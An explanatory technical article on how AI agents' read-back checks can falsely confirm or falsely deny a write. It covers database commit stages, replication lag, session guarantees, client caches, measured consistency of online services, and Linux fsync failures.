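# Read-after-write checks by AI agents: what reading back through a cache, a replica or the same session proves

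## What happens to a write, and what a read-back can show

A read-back is a read that a program makes after a write to check that the write took effect. AI agents, which are language models that act on other software through tools, often make such checks. For example, when a shop's customer moves house, an agent might call a tool that changes her address in the customer database and get a success response. It then calls a tool that fetches her record, sees the new address and reports that the change is done. The report is usually correct, but it can be wrong because the fetch may have returned the new address from somewhere other than the database's permanent storage. In a slightly different setup, the agent could have seen the old address even though the change had gone through.

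### The stages of a write

Several stages lie between the agent's request and a safely stored address. The system *acknowledges* the write when it returns a success response, whatever that response guarantees. The address is *buffered* while it is only in temporary storage, such as memory or a client's queue. The database *commits* the write when it makes the write final, so that it no longer depends on an open transaction (a group of changes that the database applies together or not at all). A write is *durable* if it will survive the failures covered by the system's guarantees, such as a crash or the loss of a server. Many databases also copy each write from the *primary*, the server that accepts writes, to one or more *replicas*, servers that hold a copy of its data. A write is *visible* to a client when that client's reads return it, so the agent may see the new address before or after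 the warehouse's software does.

Whether a write becomes visible only after all the other steps depends on the database, and sometimes on its settings. *Semi-Synchronous Replication at Facebook* (Matsunobu, 2014) lists the steps of one commit in MySQL, a widely used database. The storage engine, InnoDB, first prepares the change and forces it to disk. MySQL then writes the change to its binary log, the record from which replicas copy. This write first reaches only the operating system's file cache, in memory, and a separate call named fsync forces it to disk. Later InnoDB commits, which releases its locks on the rows and makes the change visible to other users. The primary can wait for a replica to confirm receipt either just before that commit or just after it.

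An administrator chooses whether the primary waits for a replica before or after it commits. Under AFTER_SYNC, the default according to MySQL's *Configuring Semisynchronous Replication*, the primary waits before committing, so clients see the new address only once a replica holds it too. Under AFTER_COMMIT, the primary commits and then waits, so other clients can read the new address before the agent that wrote it gets a response. If the primary fails at that moment and a replica that never processed the change takes over, those clients see the old address again. If no replica responds within a time limit, ten seconds by default, the primary stops waiting and switches to copying in the background.

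PostgreSQL normally reports success only after its log of the change has reached permanent storage. Administrators can turn that wait off. Crunchy Data's *Asynchronous Commit* explains that the server then reports success as soon as the transaction is logically complete, which speeds up short transactions, but a crash can lose the most recent ones. The setting has five values, and the client gets the same success response under all of them. Under the strictest, described on postgresqlco.nf, the server waits until a standby server has stored the change and queries there can see it.

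In MongoDB, the reader's settings matter as well as the writer's. MongoDB's *Read Isolation, Consistency, and Recency* warns that clients using the read settings "local" or "available" can see a write before the writer receives its acknowledgement, however strict an acknowledgement the writer asked for. The database may later roll that write back if another server takes over from the primary. Reads set to "majority" return only data that most of the servers have acknowledged.

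| Database and setting | Order of the stages ("visible" means to other clients) |
|---|---|
| PostgreSQL, normal commit | durable, visible, acknowledged |
| PostgreSQL, asynchronous commit | visible, acknowledged, durable |
| MySQL, AFTER_SYNC | durable on the primary, copied, visible, acknowledged |
| MySQL, AFTER_COMMIT | durable on the primary, visible, copied, acknowledged |
| MongoDB, "majority" write and "local" read | visible, copied to a majority, acknowledged |

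Under asynchronous commit, AFTER_COMMIT and MongoDB's "local" reads, a read can return the new address while the system could still lose it. *Strong and Efficient Consistency with Consistency-Aware Durability* (Ganesan, Alagappan and colleagues, 2020) closes this gap with a design that lets a write finish early but copies and stores the data before any client reads it. For many workloads, this happens in the background. A read-back would be strong evidence in such a system, since the system must make the data durable before answering, though a recent write that nobody has read can still be lost.

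### How an agent writes and checks

The agent observes none of these stages directly. A language model can change a database only through tools, in a loop that Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes. The developer supplies a list of tools and the form each tool's inputs must take. The model outputs a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. The developer's code (or, for some tools, Anthropic's servers) carries out the operation and adds the result to the conversation, and the model uses it to choose the next step. The loop repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool. Updating the address takes one round, and fetching it takes another. The model receives each tool's description and the returned result, but not the code behind the tool. It can't determine whether the fetch went to the database or to a copy in memory unless the description or the result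 includes that information.

Agents that operate a screen run the same loop, with screenshots as the read-back. Developers who follow OpenAI's *Computer use* or Google's *Computer use* execute the model's clicks and keystrokes, capture the screen and send the new screenshot back. Under Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer's code may answer a click with a bare "OK", which confirms the click but not that a form was accepted. Anthropic warns that its Claude models sometimes carry on as if an action had worked without checking the result. It suggests a prompt that has the model take a screenshot after each step, state in one sentence what it shows, and move on only after confirming the step.

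Agents have good reason to check their writes, because a success response can guarantee very little. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the standard that defines the numbered status codes web services use to report outcomes, includes one, *202 Accepted*, for a request that the server has received but not finished processing. The server may still refuse the request, and HTTP has no way to send a second status code afterwards. In the standard's words, the response is "intentionally noncommittal". Amazon's EC2, a service that rents out virtual machines, presents the same difficulty. According to AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests*, a request that changes something typically returns before the work is complete, and that work can still run into problems.

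### False confirmation and false alarm

Reading back gets around a vague response, but it may be unclear where the returned value came from. A *false confirmation* is a read-back that shows the new value although the system did not store the write, or will not keep it. Suppose the shop's tools use a *cache*, which keeps recent answers near the reader to save a trip to the database. The update tool puts the new address into the cache at once and queues the change for the database. Seconds later the database rejects the change, because the customer has moved abroad and her new postcode is too long for the field. Meanwhile, the fetch tool has returned the new address from the cache. The agent reports success, and the next parcel goes to the old address.

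A *false alarm* is a read-back that misses the new value although the write succeeded. Here the update tool writes to the primary, which commits the address and stores it on disk, while the fetch tool reads from a replica that is two seconds behind, a delay called *replication lag*. The agent sees the old address and may tell the customer that the change failed, or write the new address again. The second write does little harm unless a colleague has corrected the address in the meantime and the write overwrites that correction.

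Repeating a request that creates something can create a duplicate. AWS's *Eventual consistency in the Amazon EC2 API* describes a program that starts a virtual machine, receives its identifier in a success response, and immediately uses that identifier in another command. The command may return a "not found" error even though the machine exists. If the program responds by starting another machine, it now has two. A client token, a unique string that the caller attaches to the original request and to any repeat, prevents this. A "not found" error after a request to terminate a machine doesn't prove that the machine is gone, either. AWS warns that it could still be running. AWS recommends repeating the read with growing pauses, from a couple of seconds up to a few minutes. It also recommends pausing before the next command even after a correct read, presumably because other parts of the system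 may not have caught up.

EC2's interface is *eventually consistent*. *Don't Get Stuck in the CON Game (V3)*, by Helland, credits the phrase to Doug Terry and a 1995 paper on the Bayou system. Vogels (2009), in *Eventually Consistent*, gives the usual definition, which is that if nobody makes further updates to an item, all reads will eventually return the last updated value. He calls the time between an update and the point when every observer is guaranteed to see it the inconsistency window. During this window, a read may return an older value. The window's maximum length depends on communication delays, load and the number of replicas, and can be calculated only if nothing fails. His best-known example is the domain name system, which translates internet names into addresses and relies on caches whose entries expire after a set time. Some systems reduce the problem by guaranteeing that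 reads in a *session* reflect that session's earlier writes ("read-your-writes"). A session is a sequence of reads and writes that the system treats as coming from one client.

Vogels also gives a condition under which a read cannot miss a completed write. Suppose N servers hold a copy, W of them must confirm an update before it completes, and each read consults R of them. Any W and any R of the N servers have at least W + R − N servers in common, so if W + R > N, every read reaches at least one server that has the update. A primary with one replica that must confirm each write has N = 2, W = 2 and R = 1, so a read from either server returns the new value. If the primary does not wait for the replica, W falls to 1, W + R equals N, and a read from the replica can miss the write.

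Meeting this condition prevents that false alarm but not data loss. With W = 1 and R = N, every read consults every server, so it will find the new address. But the update can complete when only one server holds that address, and Vogels notes that durability is not guaranteed if servers fail. An agent could read back the right address many times and still lose it if that one server failed.

### The careful file transfer

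Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, asked where in a system a check belongs. Their main example is a program that must move a file from computer A's disk to computer B's disk without damage. A's file system reads the file from disk, A's network software splits it into packets, and the network carries them to B. B's network software passes the contents to the part of the transfer program on B, which asks B's file system to write them to disk. A's disk may return bad data, software on either machine may copy data incorrectly, a processor or memory chip may have a temporary fault, the network may lose, alter or duplicate packets, and either machine may crash partway through.

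Their remedy is a read-back. The original file comes with a checksum, a short value computed from its contents with enough redundancy that damage is very unlikely to go unnoticed. After the transfer, the program on B reads the file back from its disk system, recomputes the checksum and sends it to A, which compares it with the original checksum. The program declares the transfer committed only if the two match. Otherwise it may start again from the beginning.

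The check sits at the two ends because no check in the middle can replace it. A perfectly reliable network prevents lost packets but not bad disks, faulty copying or crashes, so the program still needs the final comparison. Once it has that comparison, a better network only reduces retries, though the reduction can be large. On a network that drops one packet in a hundred, a file of 100 packets arrives whole about 37% of the time, and a file of 500 packets less than 1% of the time. Saltzer and colleagues therefore treat reliability in the lower layers as a matter of performance and rely on the check at the ends for correctness.

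"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a failure on an M.I.T. network that had no end-to-end check. The network verified a checksum on each hop between gateways, so programmers assumed it was reliable. But nothing protected the data while it was stored inside a gateway, and one gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. The source files of an operating system passed through that gateway repeatedly, and their owners had to compare the damaged files by hand with old printed listings.

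The same reasoning applies to acknowledgements. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, notified the sender whenever it had delivered a message. Applications had little use for this, because delivery did not show whether the receiving computer had acted on the message. Only the receiving application could report that. The sender of a write needs confirmation that the system has stored the data safely, as Saltzer and colleagues observe of a storage system called SWALLOW.

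The file transfer check depends on B reading the file back from disk. Operating systems commonly keep recently written data in memory and answer reads from there. If B's file system did so, the same program would compute its checksum from the copy in memory instead. A match would still show that A had read its own disk correctly, that the packets had arrived intact, and that neither machine had garbled the data on its way into B's file system, but not that the data had reached B's disk correctly. The disk might store the wrong bytes, or B might crash after the match and lose the file while it was still only in memory. In either case, A would already have declared the transfer committed.

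Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline and advise identifying the end points carefully. In the shop, the agent corresponds to A, and the database's storage to B's disk. When the fetch tool reads from the cache, the check reaches only as far as the cache. It would catch a street name that the update tool had cut short but miss that the database had rejected the postcode.

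## The read-your-writes guarantee, and services that break it

Replicated systems could make a successful write look like a failed one long before AI agents used them. Grapevine, an early email system, kept copies of its data on many servers. Users who had just changed their password occasionally typed the new one and got the response "invalid password", because the login program had contacted a server that the change had not reached. Doug Terry and five colleagues at Xerox PARC used this example in 1994 when they proposed *session guarantees*, which keep what a client sees consistent with what it has done, even as it moves between servers that hold different data. *Consistency in Non-Transactional Distributed Storage Systems* (Viotti and Vukolić, 2015) credits the group with first describing these guarantees.

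The group was building Bayou, a replicated storage system for people with portable computers and intermittent connections. Any Bayou server could accept a write or answer a read, and the servers passed writes to one another in the background, a process called anti-entropy. Two servers could therefore give different answers at any moment. An application could request any combination of four guarantees within a session. To provide them, Bayou kept a record for each session. Some operations added to this record, and Bayou had to check others against it.

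| Guarantee | Requirement | Adds to the record | Needs a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read your writes | Reads reflect the session's earlier writes | Write | Read |
| Monotonic reads | Each read reflects every write that the session's earlier reads reflected | Read | Read |
| Writes follow reads | Every server places a session's write after the writes whose effects the session had already read | Read | Write |
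| Monotonic writes | Every server applies the session's writes in the session's own order | Write | Write |

Monotonic reads matter to an agent that checks more than once. Without them, the shop's agent could fetch the new address, then check again on a staler server and see the old one. The two guarantees about writes also affect people outside the session. On a bulletin board, the writes-follow-reads guarantee prevents a reply from appearing on a server before the article it answers. If someone saves a file twice, the monotonic-writes guarantee prevents the older version from replacing the newer one on any server.

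Let DB(S,t) be the ordered sequence of writes that server S has received by time t. Under the read-your-writes guarantee, if a read R follows a write W in a session, and server S performs R at time t, then W is in DB(S,t).

The read-your-writes guarantee is a condition on what the server holds, so a read can still return a different value from the one the session wrote. A colleague may have corrected the address in the meantime. But if the agent's write was accepted and the read returns a different address, another write has taken precedence, because the guarantee rules out lag in delivering the agent's write to the server.

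### How a session finds a recent enough server

A *session manager*, client-side software that handles all of a session's reads and writes, is mainly responsible for enforcing the guarantee. Whenever a server accepts a write, it gives the write a unique identifier, which the session manager adds to the session's write-set. Before each read, the session manager checks that the chosen server has received every write in the set. If the server lacks one, the session manager tries another server. If no available server has them all, it reports to the application that it can't provide the guarantee.

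That error is useful to an agent because, unlike an old address from a stale server, it doesn't look like a failed write. It means only that no reachable server has recent enough data for the read, so the agent has no reason to write the address again.

Sets of identifiers grow long, so the Xerox group replaced them with version vectors. Each server numbers the writes it accepts and keeps a vector with one entry per server, the number of the latest write it has received from that server. A server can answer a session's read if every entry in its vector is at least as large as the matching entry in the session's write vector. Suppose the shop has servers A, B and C. The agent changes the address at A, which numbers the change 12, so the session's write vector is (12, 0, 0). B's vector is (11, 30, 7). It has received only the first 11 writes from A, so the session manager passes it over. C's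 vector is (12, 28, 9), so it can answer.

Servers forward writes in order, so one number can represent all of a server's writes up to that point. If C has A's write number 12, it also has the eleven before it. The session's entire state then fits into two vectors, one for its writes and one for the writes its reads have reflected. The session manager can also skip the check while it stays with the same server, because a server never loses a write it has received.

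### What the guarantee leaves out

The definition requires only that the server has received the write. The server that accepted the new address meets this requirement immediately, even if no other server has a copy, so the guarantee does not make the address durable. Bayou also allowed two clients to make conflicting changes at different servers. The servers later agreed on a single order for the writes, and the other change could then replace an address that the agent had read back correctly.

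The guarantee covers only the session that made the write. Jepsen's *Read Your Writes*, a reference page from a group that tests databases, notes that a second process may not see a value that the first has successfully written. The shop's agent can read back the new address while the warehouse's software, reading from another server, prints a label with the old one.

The agent may also switch to a new session without noticing. A new session starts with an empty write-set, so every server passes the check, including those that lack the agent's change. The fetch can then return the old address without the database breaking its guarantee. Solving Grapevine's password problem required a session that lasted as long as the user's account, through logouts and restarts. The 1994 proposal let implementers decide how to tie a program's operations to a session and whether several machines could share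 one.

In Azure Cosmos DB, Microsoft's cloud database, a session can break when a write and a later read use different instances of the client object. The default setting, session consistency, relies on a *freshness token*, which Cosmos DB calls a session token. Each write returns a token, and a later read can include it to require data at least that new. The client library stores and sends these tokens automatically, but by default, according to Microsoft, only within a single client instance. Microsoft's *Manage consistency levels in Azure Cosmos DB* gives the example of a web application that runs on several nodes, each with its own instance. The developer has to pass the token between nodes to guarantee that one can read what another wrote. The same would apply to an update tool and a fetch tool that each create their own client.

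Recent changes in how agents reach their tools make this more likely to matter. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to outside software, which had its own sessions until 2026. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, when a tool server kept information between calls, these sessions required load balancers, which spread requests over several copies of a program, to send a client's later requests back to the same copy. Alexander (2026), in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, proposed removing the sessions, noting that client programs had never agreed on what a session meant. The July 2026 revision removed them (Model Context Protocol change list, 2026). According to the protocol's release announcement, tool servers that used to need such routing can now run behind a load balancer that sends requests to each copy in turn.

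Removing these protocol sessions, which linked the agent to its tools, does not by itself end the database sessions that link the tools to the database. But the update and the fetch may now run in different copies of the tool server, each with its own database client and therefore its own database session. Under the revised protocol, tools return an explicit handle for anything that must carry over, and the model passes that handle as an ordinary argument in its next call. A freshness token could be passed the same way if the tool's developer includes it.

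### Staying with one server

Bayou's session manager could refuse a read when it found no suitable server. Bailis (2014), in *Stickiness and Client-Server Session Guarantees*, explains why a system that must always answer can't guarantee read-your-writes. He uses the strict definition of availability from the proof of the CAP theorem. That definition requires every working server to respond to every request, even during a *network partition*, when a failure stops some machines from communicating with others.

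Suppose a partition separates servers S and T, and a client can reach only S. The client writes a new address to S, which must acknowledge the write even though it can't pass it on to T. The network then changes so that the client can reach only T, which is still cut off from S. When the client reads the address, T must respond, but it has never received the write, so it returns the old address. No design of S or T can prevent this, because the information has no path from S to T.

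The argument depends on the client moving from S to T. A client that stays with S, or with any one complete copy of the database, will always find its own writes there. Bailis and his collaborators call availability under this condition *sticky availability*, a weaker property than strict availability. It requires more of the network, since the client must still be able to reach its own copy, but much less than a rule that every client must contact a majority of the servers.

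This is harder to arrange than it sounds. Within one data centre, the routers in front of the storage servers must identify the end user behind each request, which can tie the application closely to the database. With several data centres, an operator can assign each user to a region, but this somewhat reduces availability. Bailis found this kind of routing more common in practice than the alternative of having clients keep copies of their own writes.

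Stickiness prevents false alarms by sending the read to the server that took the write, so the read can't show whether the write has reached any other server. In the partition example, an agent that stays with S will read back the new address however often it checks, even while T and every other server still hold the old one. If the warehouse reads from T, the agent's report that the change is done is premature.

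Bailis describes a contrasting design for monotonic reads, which do not need stickiness. The system withholds each write from readers until every server has it, so a client that moves between servers never sees older data than it has already read. Here, a read that returned the new address would be strong evidence that every server had received the write. But the agent would often fail to see its own recent change, and if one working server stayed cut off permanently, the change might never appear. This would frustrate a user who wants to see their edit at once, though it is more informative for an agent checking whether the edit has spread.

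### Answering from the client's own memory

According to *CausalSpartanX* (2018), a client that keeps copies of its writes can move freely between servers and still read its own writes, provided it uses its copy whenever a server returns something older. *Distributed transactional reads* (2018) describes the procedure. The client caches its latest updates and, when a server answers a read, compares the version in the answer with the cached one. If the cached version is newer, the client discards the server's answer.

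For a read-back, the discarded answer was the useful one, because it would have shown the agent that this server did not yet have the write. In this design, the client can drop an update from its cache once the system reports that the update is stable and so available to other transactions. After the client drops it, a read does depend on what the server holds. The agent can't tell which kind of read it has made unless the library reports it.

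Freitas, Leitão and colleagues (2017), in *Fine-Grained Consistency Upgrades for Online Services*, built a library of this sort for services that the developer can't modify, such as social networks. The library sits between the application and the service's public interface. When the application adds a post to a list, the library attaches an identifier and a timestamp, sends the post to the service and stores a copy in a local set. When the application reads the list, the library proceeds as follows:

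1. It fetches the list from the service and sorts it by timestamp.
2. It adds any of the client's own recent posts that are missing.
3. It returns the newest N posts, where N was 25 in the experiments.

The library contacts the service on each read, but it includes the client's own recent post in the result whether or not the service returned it. If the service acknowledges an agent's post and a spam filter deletes it a second later, the agent will still find the post when it reads the list, because the library is designed to put it back. Reads will falsely confirm that the post is there until 25 newer posts push it out of the list.

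This would be hard to detect from the library's performance. On Facebook, the library added at most about 100 milliseconds to a read, even when enforcing all four guarantees. On a Redis database that the researchers ran themselves, with replicas in Oregon, Ireland and Tokyo, enforcing read-your-writes added only microseconds. To stay within services' rate limits, the library makes only one call to the service for each operation the application requests, so it cannot keep reading until the post appears.

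Whether a client library can provide read-your-writes depends on the definition. The 1994 definition requires the server that performs the read to have received the write, and it leaves out client caches for simplicity. Viotti and Vukolić similarly allow only replicas that have applied a client's earlier writes to carry out its reads. Freitas and colleagues define the guarantee by its results, so a violation occurs when a client's read lacks something that client wrote. A cache can meet this last definition even if no server holds the data. The difference hardly matters to someone using an app, but it matters to an agent checking its own write, because a read answered from a client cache hasn't tested a server.

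Bailis explains the need for the guarantee with the example of a user who posts a tweet and refreshes the page. Without read-your-writes, the user can't tell whether the update succeeded or was lost, and may post it again. The guarantee prevents that duplicate. But if the client meets the guarantee by reading from a cache, the user sees the tweet whether or not the update was lost, and has no reason to suspect a loss. Bailis regards the benefit as often a matter of user experience rather than data integrity, which seems right.

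### Four online services, measured from outside

Developers often can't look up which of these guarantees an online service offers. In *Characterizing the Consistency of Online Services*, Freitas, Leitão and colleagues (2016) tested Facebook's news feed ("Feed"), Facebook Groups, Google+ and Blogger through their public interfaces. They ran test programs in Oregon, Ireland and Tokyo for about a month per service, completing 8,183 tests.

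Of these tests, 4,111 were designed to expose failures of the session guarantees. The program in one location posted two messages. When the program in the next location read the second message, it posted two of its own, and the program in the third location then did the same. Meanwhile, all three programs read the list of posts about every 300 milliseconds until they had all read the sixth message. A test counted as a read-your-writes failure if any program read the list and one of its own earlier posts was missing. In the other 4,072 tests, all three programs posted at nearly the same moment, to test how far the lists they read diverged.

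| Share of tests with a failure | Facebook Feed | Google+ | Facebook Groups | Blogger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read your writes | 99% | 22% | None | None |
| Monotonic reads | 46% | 25% | One test | None |
| Monotonic writes | 89% | 6% | 93% | None |

These figures are the shares of tests with at least one bad read. On Feed, each program made about 14 reads per test, and most failures occurred in tests where a program missed its own posts only once or twice. An agent that read back once would therefore have got a false alarm much less than 99% of the time. On Google+, more than half of the affected tests contained several failures, which usually occurred at only one of the three locations.

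The Feed result also needs a different explanation from the others. Feed returned only a selection of posts, based on how interesting each was likely to be to the reader, so a post could be missing because Facebook's ranking had left it out, even if every server was up to date. The study's definition assumed that a read returns everything written so far. In their 2017 paper, Freitas and colleagues revised the definition for services that return only the newest posts, and counted a failure only when a read includes one of the client's older posts but omits a newer one. Even this revised test can't separate lag from ranking by interest.

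A study from inside Facebook at about the same time supports the same conclusion. It logged requests to TAO, the company's store for its social graph, and found that only 0.0004% of reads of individual objects would have returned something different in a system where every read reflects the latest completed write. The two studies measured different layers and different guarantees, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap between them suggests that many of the apparently missing writes an outside program encounters may arise above the storage layer, where waiting for a replica to catch up won't help.

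Facebook Groups had a fault that was easier to trace. Its timestamps were precise only to the second, and when one program posted twice in the same second, the two posts always came back in reverse order. The reversal appeared from every location, which suggests a fixed rule for breaking ties. An agent that checked only whether its posts existed would have found both, but one that posted a question and then a correction, and checked only the top of the list, could have concluded that the correction was missing.

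The Google+ figures also have limitations. The researchers could post only "moments", a little-used feature, and all three programs shared a single account. Freitas (2019), in *Characterizing and Enforcing Consistency of Online Services*, cautions that ordinary users of the website may have seen something different. Blogger's clean record suggests but doesn't prove that it offered the guarantee, since a failure may not have occurred during the tests. After the experiments, Google+ dropped moments and Facebook stopped letting programs read the news feed through this interface, so nobody can repeat those two measurements.

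The study does show that a popular service can acknowledge a write and then omit it from the same client's next read. This surprised Freitas and colleagues, because the Bayou work had shown two decades earlier that even loosely synchronised systems can provide session guarantees. An AI agent would usually wait longer before reading than the study's programs did, because the model has to generate its next request first. That delay would avoid some false alarms, but Google+ often took seconds to bring different locations into agreement.

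Newer measurements of this kind are scarce. Freitas's thesis reprints the 2016 results without a new run. Companies' incident reports occasionally give figures, but only for days when something went wrong. Oso, which runs an online service for checking permissions, describes one such day in *Write delays for certain customers* (2025). On 22 September 2025, one customer accidentally cleared and reloaded its entire production dataset. The writes entered a queue that was shared with other customers and handled one write at a time. Other customers' changes waited behind them, and some reads were out of date by as much as 258 minutes. An agent following AWS's advice to repeat a read with growing pauses, up to a few minutes, could have given up hours before its change appeared.

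## A file read back from the operating system's memory

A read-back can mislead even on a single computer. Suppose the shop's agent raises the delivery charge in a settings file from €4 to €5, prints the file and sees €5. The printed text almost certainly came from the computer's memory rather than its disk. If the power fails a moment later, the charge in the file may revert to €4.

Disks are much slower than main memory, so operating systems keep recently used pieces of files, called pages, in a *page cache* in memory. When a program calls write(), the kernel (the core of the operating system) changes the page in memory, marks it "dirty" and returns success. The write is now acknowledged but only buffered. When a program calls read(), the kernel looks in the page cache first and reads from the disk only if the page isn't there. From time to time the kernel copies dirty pages to the disk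 and marks them "clean".

All programs on the machine share this cache, so reading the file with a different program doesn't make the check independent. If the agent writes the file with a Python script and prints it with a shell command, both use the same cached copy. The printout doesn't show that the text has reached the disk, but it does show that the agent changed the right file, that the text is complete and that it has left any editor's buffer. For most edits, a mistake in one of those steps is more likely than a failure to reach the disk.

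A program that needs its data to survive a crash calls fsync(), which writes a file's modified pages from memory to the storage device and waits until the device reports that it has finished. According to the Linux man-pages' *fsync(2)*, this includes flushing the drive's own cache. The call doesn't necessarily save the file's entry in its directory, which requires a separate fsync() on the directory. An agent that creates a file could therefore force its contents to disk and still lose its name in a crash.

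### One failed write, step by step

Rebello, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Can Applications Recover from fsync Failures?*, examined what memory and disk contain after fsync fails. They tested the file systems ext4, XFS and Btrfs on Linux kernel 5.2.11. A module placed between the file system and the disk made one chosen write fail and let the others through. One workload changed a page inside an existing file, as databases do with tables, and the other added pages to the end of a file, as programs do with logs.

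The file in the single-page test had three pages of 4 kilobytes each. The test program changed the middle page, called fsync twice, waited 40 seconds and closed the file. The second fsync was there to show what happens when a program retries. In its "ordered" mode, ext4 keeps a journal, a log of pending changes, for metadata such as a file's size and modification time, but not for the contents. When the write of the middle page failed, events ran as follows:

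1. The program calls write(). Ext4 puts the new contents in the page cache and marks the page dirty. The disk still has the old contents.
2. The program calls fsync. Ext4 sends the page to the disk, the write fails, and fsync returns an input/output error. Ext4 marks the page clean anyway and leaves the new contents in it.
3. The program calls fsync again. Ext4 finds no dirty pages, so it doesn't resend the data. It records the file's new modification time in the journal, and fsync returns success.
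4. During the pause, ext4 copies the modification time from the journal to its permanent place on the disk.

Programs that read the file get the new contents until the kernel evicts the page to free memory or the machine restarts, and the old contents after that. The modification time doesn't reveal the failure, because the disk holds the new time with the old data. If the shop's agent had ignored the first error and tried fsync again, the second call would have succeeded and reading the file back would have shown the new price, even though that price never reached the disk.

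| File system | Page in memory after the failed write | Same page on disk | Which fsync reported the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ext4, ordered mode | New contents | Old contents | The first |
| ext4, data mode | New contents | Old contents | The next one |
| XFS | New contents | Old contents | The first |
| Btrfs | Old contents | Old contents | The first |

All three file systems marked the page clean, and none retried the write. Ext4's developers were thinking of users who pull out a USB stick while it is in use. The kernel can never write those pages, and if they stayed dirty, it could not reclaim their memory. The FreeBSD operating system keeps a page dirty after a failed write unless the device has gone, so a later fsync tries the write again.

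Btrfs writes changes to new locations and never overwrites data in place. After the fsync failed, it also put the old contents back in memory, so a read-back would have correctly shown €4.

Ext4's data mode also writes file contents to the journal, so fsync can succeed once they are there. If the later copy to their permanent location fails, the error appears only at the next fsync, which may be for a different change. Rebello and colleagues say this mode gives "a false sense of durability", since some developers accept its slower writes for safety.

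When a write at the end of a file failed, ext4 still lengthened the file to include the unwritten page. Once that page left memory, reads returned whatever that part of the disk had held before. In a longer version of the study, Rebello, Patel and colleagues (2021) added a workload that created two files in one directory. It successfully called fsync on the first file and on the directory. Ext4 then failed to copy the directory's updated page from the journal to its permanent place, and recorded the failure only in the system log. When the workload created the second file, ext4 reread the old directory page from the disk, and the first file vanished from the listing while the machine was still running. An agent that listed the directory after creating the first file would have seen it there.

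Kernel developers have since changed XFS in a way that makes read-backs less useful. Wong (2022), in *iomap*, a patch to code that XFS uses for writing files, describes XFS as the only Linux file system that discarded a page after a write error and reread the disk. This doesn't fit the 2020 tests, in which XFS kept the new contents and Btrfs went back to the old ones, but the patch and the tests may concern failures at different points in a write. Wong called the XFS behaviour "a rude awakening for user programs" because a file would seem to revert to an earlier version. That would have helped an agent reading back its own write to notice the failure. Linux 5.19 adopted the patch, partly to bring XFS into line with the other file systems, according to the *iomap* announcement on the Linux kernel mailing list. Machines with older kernels may still behave the old way, and in March 2026 Liu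 (2026), in *iomap*, proposed the same change for the long-term version 5.15.

### How PostgreSQL lost data by trying again

PostgreSQL used to treat a successful retry of fsync as proof that the data was on disk. When a transaction commits, PostgreSQL normally forces a record of the change to its write-ahead log and updates the table files later. At intervals, a checkpoint writes the accumulated changes to the table files, calls fsync on each file and then discards the log records it no longer needs. If fsync failed on a table file, PostgreSQL called it again. On Linux, the failed call had marked the pages clean, so the second call could succeed without writing anything. PostgreSQL then discarded the log records, which held the only good copy of the changes on the disk.

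Querying the table before that point would not have revealed the problem, because the correct rows were still in memory. According to Rebello and colleagues, PostgreSQL had used fsync incorrectly for 20 years before a user's corrupted data exposed the mistake.

PostgreSQL's developers responded by no longer trusting memory after a failed flush. They adopted the patch in *PANIC on fsync failure* (Ringer, 2018) that November. The server now deliberately crashes when it can't flush a data file, then restarts, rebuilds its state from the log and repeats the checkpoint. The PostgreSQL wiki's *Fsync Errors* reports that the fix was also applied to older versions, back to 9.4, and that MySQL and MongoDB made similar changes.

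Crashing was still the default in PostgreSQL 18, the current release until version 19 came out in November 2026. PostgreSQL's *Error Handling* describes a setting, data_sync_retry, that makes the server keep running and try again at a later checkpoint. It advises administrators to turn this on only after investigating how their operating system treats the data in memory, because a second attempt may report success after the data has been lost.

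### Five applications and the same fault

Rebello and colleagues then tested how five widely used data stores cope when fsync fails. They built CuttleFS, a file system with its own page cache. It could imitate how ext4, XFS and Btrfs react to a failed fsync, and it could evict pages on command. Each test inserted or updated one value while a single write failed. They then read all the values back under four conditions, with and without restarting the application, and with and without evicting pages from the cache.

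The table shows what happened when CuttleFS imitated XFS and ext4's ordered mode.

| Application | Response to the failed fsync | Errors in later reads |
|---|---|---|
| Redis | Reports success without checking fsync's result | An old, missing or corrupted value after Redis restarts and the page has left memory |
| LMDB | Reports failure | The new value after a machine restart |
| LevelDB | Reports failure | The new value if LevelDB restarts while its log is still in the page cache |
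| SQLite, write-ahead log mode | Reports failure | The new value, under the same conditions as LevelDB |
| SQLite, rollback mode | Reports failure | The new value, or a corrupted one, after the page has left memory |
| PostgreSQL | Crashes and restarts | The new value after the restart |

Redis gives a false confirmation because it answers reads from its own memory. An agent could read the value back correctly for as long as Redis kept running. Even restarting Redis might not expose the loss, because Redis rebuilds its data from its log file, and the page cache may still hold the good copy of that file.

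The other applications mostly made the opposite mistake. LevelDB, for instance, reported the failure and left the new value out of its memory, so a read-back would also have indicated that the write had failed. But after a restart, LevelDB could find the entry in the cached copy of its log and apply it. By then, an agent might have told the customer that the change had failed. PostgreSQL's crash-and-restart fix has the same weakness, since the restarted server may read its log from the page cache. Rebello and colleagues recommend that applications read from the disk itself when they recover. PostgreSQL avoided this error when the researchers configured it to bypass the page cache for its log.

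The results were worse with ext4's data mode. All five applications could report success and later return an old, missing or corrupted value, because fsync succeeded before the final write failed.

A developer of LMDB disputed the method on the OpenLDAP mailing list. LMDB's error occurred only when the part of a page that LMDB needed reached the disk and another part of it didn't. The developer argued that a disk that can't write a sector usually can't read it either, so a later read would return an error instead of the new value. Many modern drives also write 4 kilobytes as a single unit, so they can't leave a page of that size half-written. The study simulated only temporary faults, so the objection weakens its result for LMDB.

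It weakens the findings about file systems less. Those findings didn't depend on half-written pages, and the kernel marks the page clean before anyone tries to read the disk again. If the fault is permanent, a read after eviction may return an error instead of the old price, but the agent's earlier read-back from memory would have looked just as successful. Temporary faults also occur, for example when a machine briefly loses its connection to network storage. The developer called the results for ext4's data mode "certainly disturbing", though LMDB's developers already recommended turning that mode off. The study doesn't estimate how often any of these faults happen in practice.

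### Checks that reach past memory

The result of the first fsync is better evidence than any number of ordinary reads. An agent can get it by having the script that writes the file call fsync before closing it and report any error. Many simple ways of writing a file, such as redirecting a shell command's output, never call fsync.

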